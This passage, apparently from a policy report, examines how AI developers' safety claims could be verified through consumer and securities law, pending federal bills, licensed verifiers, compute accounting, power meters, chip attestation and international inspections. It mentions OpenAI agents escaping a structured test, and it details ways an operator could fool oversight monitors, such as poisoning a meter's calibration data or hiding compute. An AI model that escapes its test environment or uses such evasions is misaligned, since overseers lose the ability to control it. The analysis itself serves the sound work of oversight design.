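- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover events like the attack on Hugging Face.

The experts' recommendations were due by 16 November. The second idea would make the most difference to an outsider reading a system card, because someone independent would have compared the card with the company's records. The legislature would still have to enact the idea.

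### False safety claims under older laws

American law prohibited companies from making deceptive claims about their products long before there were any AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias. A developer might face the same charge if it advertised a model as thoroughly tested for misuse when two employees had spent only a day testing it.

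In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry that began in the summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models.

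A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law. But it stops a company from limiting the FTC's inquiry to topics it is happy to discuss, which METR could not do at OpenAI. An investigator could compare what a company said about its monitoring with what its engineers wrote to each other that week.

The FTC's power to impose fines is more limited, because it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and fines follow only if the company breaks the order. Those fines can be very large, such as the $5 billion Facebook paid in 2019 for breaching a 2012 privacy order. The FTC also focuses mainly on consumers, so if a company made a false statement about a model that only its own staff used, the commission might struggle to show that the statement had affected anyone's decision to buy.

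Investors have more reason to care about such a model, because an accident with it could ruin the company. If the registration statement for a share sale contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. For other public statements, such as a blog post or a chief executive's interview, investors have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. They sue for the money they lost on their shares, so at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a claim could be far larger than any fine under SB 53. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring charges itself. In 2024 two investment firms paid it a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

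Under consumer and securities law, courts can punish false claims but seldom punish vague optimism such as "We take safety seriously", which gives companies another reason to prefer vague claims to testable ones. Neither body of law generally requires developers to make precise claims about their safety tests. To require them, a legislature has to specify what companies must say.

### The bills before Congress

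Three federal bills, none of which had passed by early December 2026, would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan; Rep. Jay Obernolte co-led the July version | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
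| What someone would verify | Whether large developers follow their frameworks, and whether the very largest keep catastrophic risk acceptable | Whether an advanced model should get the approval it needs for release | Whether a model meets the government's safety standards, before the company uses or releases it |
| Who would verify it | Independent auditors, and licensed IVOs for the very largest | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
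| How the government could stop a model | Emergency order | Refusing approval | Blocking release, or an emergency order |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill as introduced in July. A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Large developers would have to publish a framework that met federal minimum requirements and pay for an annual audit of whether they followed it. The public would see a redacted version of the audit. The auditor would have to be competent but would not need a licence, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out in a defence of the bill.

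The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether their safeguards were good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. A provisional suspension would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. Most other breaches would cost up to $1 million a day, so a company that ignored the law for a year could owe $365 million, much more than under California's law.

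The standard the IVO would apply is difficult because the bill counts risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One competent verifier might put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in 10,000 and another at one in 100, and no measurement available today would settle which was right. One could then approve a model that the other rejected, without either misapplying the law.

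The MONITOR Act is stricter about release and would require approval before any advanced model could reach the public. Hashim and colleagues regard this as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. However, the test would come at release, and a model can do damage before then.

The SAFE AI Act covers that earlier period by having government evaluators test models before a company's own staff start using them widely. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against outsiders. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill "brings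 in an outside set of eyes". The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, and frontier companies release several generations of models in that time.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. Its definitions appear to exclude that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside red teaming and other structured tests. OpenAI's agents escaped from a structured test, and most of them ran on a model the company had not released.

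Between June and November, federal proposals on AI narrowed the range of state laws they would override. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In July, the FRONTIER Act would still have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's revision of 19 November would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by early December.

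These bills will lapse in January unless they pass first. Democrats will then control Congress, and some Republicans may support them, but President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and resisted anything that might slow it down, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

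### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Some of the companies that an AI law would bind are pushing for one. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would make the largest developers publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. But the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it even harder to stop a dangerous release.

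Dario Amodei proposed further requirements in an essay on 30 November, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Developers would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside the companies. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but he opposed a general pause. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

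Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit, for example when large companies support requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. The charge is plausible in general, because Anthropic could easily afford a $1 million audit that could ruin a start-up. It fits Anthropic's published framework less well, because the framework would exempt any company with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in yearly research spending.

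The interests of the largest companies could still distort the rules. A waiting period would slow Anthropic, but a leading company loses little if its competitors have to wait too. The October draft's limits on state laws and on emergency powers would also have benefited Anthropic directly. Sacks objected to a plan for more regulation and Hashim objected to a plan with too little, but both suspected that a company was writing rules to suit itself. Lawmakers can use a company's ideas and still guard against self-serving rules by deciding for themselves who appoints the verifiers and who can stop a model.

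### Licensing private verifiers

The IVOs in California's law and the FRONTIER Act come from an older proposal. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies left to themselves have too little reason to be strict. They proposed that the government decide what outcomes it wants, such as a ceiling on some kind of harm, and license private regulators that show they can achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators and obey it. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would monitor the results and revoke the licences of those that failed.

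Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, proposes a voluntary version in which developers that took part would get some protection from lawsuits. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that Fathom also leaves out the meaningful penalties that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose on a company. A Fathom verifier could only withhold its certificate, and would lose a paying client by doing so.

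The protection from lawsuits has to be valuable enough to attract developers. If a certificate protected a company from most claims, nearly every company would want one, but certified companies would have less reason to worry about dangers their verifiers had missed. California's protection is so limited that it does little to reduce companies' caution, but for the same reason it may attract few developers. The FRONTIER Act avoids this trade-off by making verification compulsory for the largest companies.

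Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act because it would set one public standard without writing a particular test into law. This is an advantage because a test can become useless within a year. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also hopes that independent verifiers would "insulate the facts" from politics. The government has a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so a company might reasonably prefer that officials not judge its safety. Scholl doubts that independent verifiers would keep politics out, and notes that good evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics.

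### The lesson of the credit rating agencies

Scholl's main objection is that financial incentives can defeat the safeguards Fathom relies on. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit rating agencies to grade the bundles. An agency that refused to give the top grade could lose the business to a more obliging competitor. The agencies had the same safeguards of competition, government recognition and reputations to protect. They still gave top grades to bundles that didn't deserve them, because the fees came at once, while the penalties came years later and were never large enough to threaten a firm's survival.

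A verifier might do the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a verifier worth $100 million earns $5 million a year from a developer that will leave if it gets a bad report. Leniency is worth $50 million over ten years, so it pays unless it has more than a 50% chance of destroying the verifier. A fine above $100 million would not deter the verifier any further, because it has only $100 million to lose.

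Scholl thinks AI may be a harder case than finance or construction. People who buy a building generally want a strict fire code, since they would suffer in a fire. Some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier, because the worst harms would fall on other people.

Fathom proposes that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice. But a regulator with only three licensed verifiers might hesitate to close one. Scholl observes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000. When disasters are rare, one might be the first sign that a verifier's work had failed, so the regulator would have to look for smaller signs, for instance by having a second team repeat part of each assessment without warning.

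After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers proposed assigning rating agencies at random, so that banks could not choose the most lenient one. Scholl replies that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. The pollution audits in Gujarat, which combined random assignment with bonuses for accuracy, suggest that verifiers can be assigned at random and still have an incentive to improve, at least when they report facts that a second team can recheck.

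Others would have the government assess companies itself, at least at first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier companies to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly argues that because no private market for assurance exists yet, the government should provide the service and hand it over gradually if a healthy market develops, while always keeping the power to step in.

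Government testers would not depend on developers for fees, and if the law guaranteed them access, they would not depend on developers' goodwill either. But they would need enough skilled staff to keep up with every release, and AI companies can pay those people far more. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement for testing before release would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's small testing body, grew enough to handle the work. An understaffed agency might delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

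## Auditing institutions together with software and hardware

Private verifiers and government testers both depend on the company they are checking for most of their evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on companies' own figures for the amount of computing used to train a model. None of the three had an independent technical way to check those figures, even though legal duties can depend on them.

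Suppose a company claims that it did a risk assessment before every training run above an agreed size. An auditor can check this more reliably by comparing what people say with what software and machines record, because someone who falsifies one kind of evidence then has to make the others match.

### One claim, three kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
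| Institutional: the list of runs, dated approvals, interviews | Who assessed the risks, what they concluded and who approved the run | The list omits a run, someone backdates an approval, or staff lie or don't know |
| Software: job logs and tamper-evident records | Which job ran, when, on which chips and from which starting point | Engineers run a job outside the logging system, or an entry is false when they write it |
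| Hardware: chip inventory, power use and attestation (a chip's signed statement of what it is running) | How many chips the company has, when they were busy and roughly how much they did | The inventory omits some chips, and a busy chip does not reveal why it was busy |

Suppose the approval for one run is dated 3 March and the job log shows the run starting on 10 March, but the power records show the same chips under a steady heavy load from 24 February. The chips may have been running something else, so the auditor would ask which job it was. An engineer might explain that it was a two-week trial of the same model. Whether a trial counts as part of the run depends on the company's rule. The auditor could find the discrepancy from the power records, but would need people and documents to resolve it.

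The company could prevent some arguments about dates by giving the auditor a hash of each risk assessment before the run starts. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The auditor could therefore detect if the assessment was later replaced, without having to read it in advance.

Tamper-evident logs use the same technique. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. A company could still rebuild the whole chain undetected unless it regularly gave the latest fingerprint to an outsider. It could also write false entries to begin with. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a log of this kind for training, acknowledges that checking the log does not show that the company carried out the training correctly.

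Logs also help the auditor detect when a company splits a run to stay below the agreed size. The company might list one run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations as four runs of 5 × 10²⁴. If the logs show that each run after the first started from the weights the previous one produced, the auditor can add them together.

### Compute accounting

The claim covers every run, so the auditor also has to look for runs missing from the list. One approach, which researchers call compute accounting, is to show that the company had too little computing power left over for another run. The auditor estimates how much computing the company's chips did, subtracts the logged jobs and asks what explains the rest.

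As an illustration, suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that they average 40% of that speed for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The total is

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.07 × 10²⁵ operations

The auditor can estimate the number of operations in a logged training job from the model's design. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the numbers that make up a model) by the number of tokens of training data, then by six. A model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If that was the only logged job, about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations are unexplained, or 13% of the total. METR might be unable to check this step at Anthropic, since it can't see the models' architecture.

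The unexplained computing is enough for two unreported runs if the agreed size is 10²⁴ operations, but for only about a quarter of a run if it is 10²⁵. But a run can last for months, and the same gap over four months would add up to about 1.09 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor who looked at each month separately could miss a run of more than 10²⁵ operations.

The 40%, called utilisation, is the least certain number in the calculation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and how well engineers have set it up. An error of five percentage points greatly changes the result.

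| Utilisation | Total operations | Unexplained | Compared with 10²⁴ | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.81 × 10²⁵ | 0.14 × 10²⁴ | 14% of a run | 1% of a run |
| 40% | 2.07 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 runs | 27% of a run |
| 45% | 2.33 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 runs | 53% of a run |

The auditor would have to know this cluster's average utilisation to within about two percentage points to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations. The higher threshold of 10²⁵ requires less precision, because utilisation would have to reach 54% before the gap was large enough for a run of that size in one month.

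An honest company can also have a gap, because chips often repeat calculations during training when storing the earlier results would take too much memory. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a company might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. In the illustration, if the log counts each calculation once and the 40% includes the repeats, about 15% of repeated work would explain the whole gap.

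Baker and colleagues describe three ways to make the estimate harder to exploit. The first is to assume that the company used its chips efficiently, so it can't pass off hidden work as waste. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the logged job should have taken 10 million chip-hours, but the 20,000 chips ran for 14.4 million. The company would have to explain the other 4.4 million, even if the only cause was inefficiency. To avoid accusing honest companies, the auditor could help them reach the assumed efficiency. The second way is to estimate operations from physical measurements and cap the repeated work. The third is to check whether the chips' power use over time matches the jobs in the log.

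None of this helps if the inventory is wrong. If the company also rented 5,000 similar chips for the month without listing them, those chips could perform another 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation. The company could train an unreported model on them while its records for the 20,000 listed chips still balanced. Two months of renting would be enough for a run above 10²⁵ operations.

The auditor would have to look for the rented cluster in contracts, invoices and bank statements, or hear about it from an employee. Cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable today, but each provider's records cover only its own customers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers could also rent capacity in another country. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location tracking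 for exported advanced chips. A House committee passed it in 2026 and senators put a companion version into the annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Tracking could show where a chip is, but the auditor would still need to know who rented it.

### How much a power meter can tell

An outsider could check the logs against readings from a power meter it owns, since every operation takes energy. But the energy per operation varies, so a company can choose number formats, data and chip speeds that make its declared work use unusually little energy, then use the energy saved for undeclared work.

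In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computing a company could hide this way, as a fraction of the machine's full capacity in the number format the company declared. Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave an upper limit of 1.16, which can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work could hide at least 0.41. With extra restrictions and the ability to rerun declared work under known conditions, the upper limit fell to 0.059. If that figure held for the illustrative cluster, whose full capacity is 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations a month, the company could still hide about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a month, which is more than the gap the auditor was trying to explain.

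Power meters are better at detecting training than at measuring it. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. The cycle repeats about once a second. In simulations from Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a meter that took two or more readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

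The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the cycle. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of such runs. In small experiments, this disguise also meant that training took 93% more computing to reach the same result. These findings come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet repeated them in a real one. Other work with a regular cycle would also set off the detector, so an alarm would be a reason to ask questions but would not prove that training had taken place.

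A sensor on the chip's power cable gives a clearer signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached one to a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the supply current during permitted work. A monitor built to detect departures from these recordings caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a small model of 168 million parameters and did not include an operator who studied the monitor and adapted to it.

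### Confirming that the tested model is the deployed model

A risk assessment is of little use if the company assessed one model and released another. The simplest check is for the auditor to compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with a fingerprint of the weights on the company's servers. A match means the files are the same, but a mismatch shows only that something changed. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. The auditor could test the compressed version, or watch the company make it from the tested one. The fingerprint should also cover the model's standing instructions, filters and tools.

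This check depends on the server reporting the right fingerprint, and the company controls the server. Attestation is meant to solve this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the server starts, trusted parts of the hardware fingerprint the software it loads. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the fingerprint and the number together. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip loaded that software, and the random number shows that the signature wasn't made earlier and reused. If the software fingerprints the weights before using them, the auditor can trace the answer back to the tested model.

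This already works on a small scale. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a deployment that ties the permitted software and its start-up settings to the attestation, and starts the model-serving program only after checking the GPU. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), attestation existed in the large providers' underlying cloud systems in May 2026, but customers could not request it through the ordinary interface. Certificates showing which model produced each answer still needed research.

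Until providers offer attestation, an auditor can compare the tested model's answers with those of the public service. This requires the company to keep the tested version available, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to a model even after an update replaces it. Occasional substitutions are hard to detect. If the company sent 2% of requests to another model, an auditor who sent 100 requests would have about a 13% chance of never reaching it (0.98¹⁰⁰).

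Confidential computing, a related technique, hides data from a machine's owner while a program uses the data. A developer could supply its model and an auditor could supply secret test questions, and each would learn only the final score. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that recent chips can already do some of this, but doubts that the protection would withstand every attack by a state. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) points out that attested tests also require much less computation than purely mathematical proofs.

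### Proving how a company trained a model

An auditor may also want to confirm that a model came from the training run in the log. One method is to save the model's state at many points during the run and rerun a few of the steps between them. If each step has a 1% chance of being rerun, a single false step goes undetected 99% of the time, but the chance that 300 false steps all go undetected is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

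Rerunning training steps used to require storing enormous files. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the storage needed by recording a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, along with fingerprints of the training data. A verifier can later check whether the company used a particular piece of data. They tested the method on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and it slowed their largest run by at most 19%. Some published models have a trillion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest model tested. The fast version also relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program, but a well-funded company or government might be able to.

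Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that assumption. They show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a company could commit to its weights and training data by publishing fingerprints of them, then prove facts about the data to an auditor who never sees it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes early prototypes of these proofs for training. Speed is the main obstacle. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second for each training step of a model with only 10 million parameters.

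| Method | Demonstrated by late 2026 | Not yet demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the software that serves a model | A working deployment | Routine use by customers of the major providers |
| Proof of training by rerunning random steps | Models of up to 2 billion parameters | Frontier models, or security against a very capable cheat |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Small prototypes | Practical speed on large models |
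| Current sensor on a chip | One chip and a small model | Large clusters, or an operator who adapts |
| Power meter for a data centre | Simulations | Measurements at a real site |
| Tamper-resistant operation counter inside a chip | Ordinary counters for debugging | A working prototype |

Counters built into chips would make compute accounting much more precise, because the auditor would no longer have to guess the utilisation. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into wide enough use. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the two highest AI Assurance Levels technically out of reach, and several items in the right-hand column help explain why.

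Even a perfect proof of training covers only the run it describes. It would show that the company trained that model as it said, but not whether the company also trained a second model on a rented cluster.

### Keys, meters and alarms

Technical evidence in turn depends on people. A chip's attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's control of the signing keys. Anyone who stole a key could forge statements from a chip, and a government might force a manufacturer in its own country to help it cheat. An auditor would want to know who can use the keys, how the manufacturer would discover a theft and how quickly it would cancel the stolen keys.

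A company could also undermine a monitor that relies on meters by secretly training a model while the auditor records permitted work. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level made the monitor miss one form of hidden training entirely. The monitor raised no alarm on permitted work either, so nothing looked wrong. The auditor could not have found the problem by running ordinary training as a test, because the monitor still detected ordinary training. An inspector who watched the recording session and controlled which jobs ran would do more to prevent this than a better sensor.

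Somebody also has to respond to alarms. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip, but 20,000 chips with the same rate would produce about 2,300 an hour. An auditor would have to combine the signals before anyone could investigate them. The company and the auditor would also need to agree beforehand who receives an alarm, how long the company has to explain it and what happens if it can't. If only the company's own operations staff saw the alarms, the monitor would be little better than an internal log. Some proposed devices could also shut chips down, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown so that no single party can abuse the power.

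In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that the developer need not be the only one to hold tamper-evident records of what a model did. If an auditor also holds a copy, the company can't quietly erase the record, but the auditor then has to protect that copy from thieves.

To check the claim about risk assessments, an auditor could start today with billing records, job logs, approvals and interviews. These would probably expose a careless company. Catching a company that had planned its deception would depend more on an insider coming forward, at least until the meters and proofs improve. Even with perfect meters, someone would have to read the risk assessments and judge whether they were any good.

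### Checks between rival states

A rival state is harder to audit than a company because it controls the courts, the police and most of the witnesses, and may itself be cheating. Nuclear powers have faced this problem for decades. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia in force from 2011, allowed each side up to 18 short inspections a year. Inspectors could confirm how many warheads a missile carried without learning how the warheads worked. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites these limited, highly structured inspections as a precedent for data centres, where inspectors might count chips and check their serial numbers without seeing any models.

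Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Monitoring factories might also work for chips, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Counting chips as they left its factories would give inspectors a total to compare with each country's declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical agreement under which states declare the location, specifications and identifier of every advanced AI chip, and inspectors also look for undeclared sites. A factory count would help reveal a secret cluster that compute accounting at declared sites would miss.

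Unlike a missile, a chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Inspectors would therefore need continuous monitoring as well as visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance alongside its inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require owners to switch off chips that nobody can monitor well enough, and inspectors to check that they stay off. States that earn a lot of money from AI would probably resist that rule.

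Nuclear inspectors, like financial auditors, treat a refusal to cooperate as a possible sign of a violation. The inspectors also rely heavily on seals and cameras that reveal tampering, which are easier to build than tamper-proof equipment. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI hardware, so that tampering can be detected even if it isn't prevented.

States would be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors near their models. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a jointly verified data centre where both sides could run agreed checks on secret data without either side taking the data away. They conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states probably could after about five years of serious effort. Estimates for hardware-based checks between states from other experts, who advised the UN Scientific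 Advisory Board, ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

China and the United States have so far agreed on little that either could check. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping both said that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In September, officials had discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

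*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries, discusses how to turn shared goals into claims that each side could check, and calls for joint research that both would trust. Such work will also need official partners. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. American officials would therefore not know which one to contact about a disputed meter reading.
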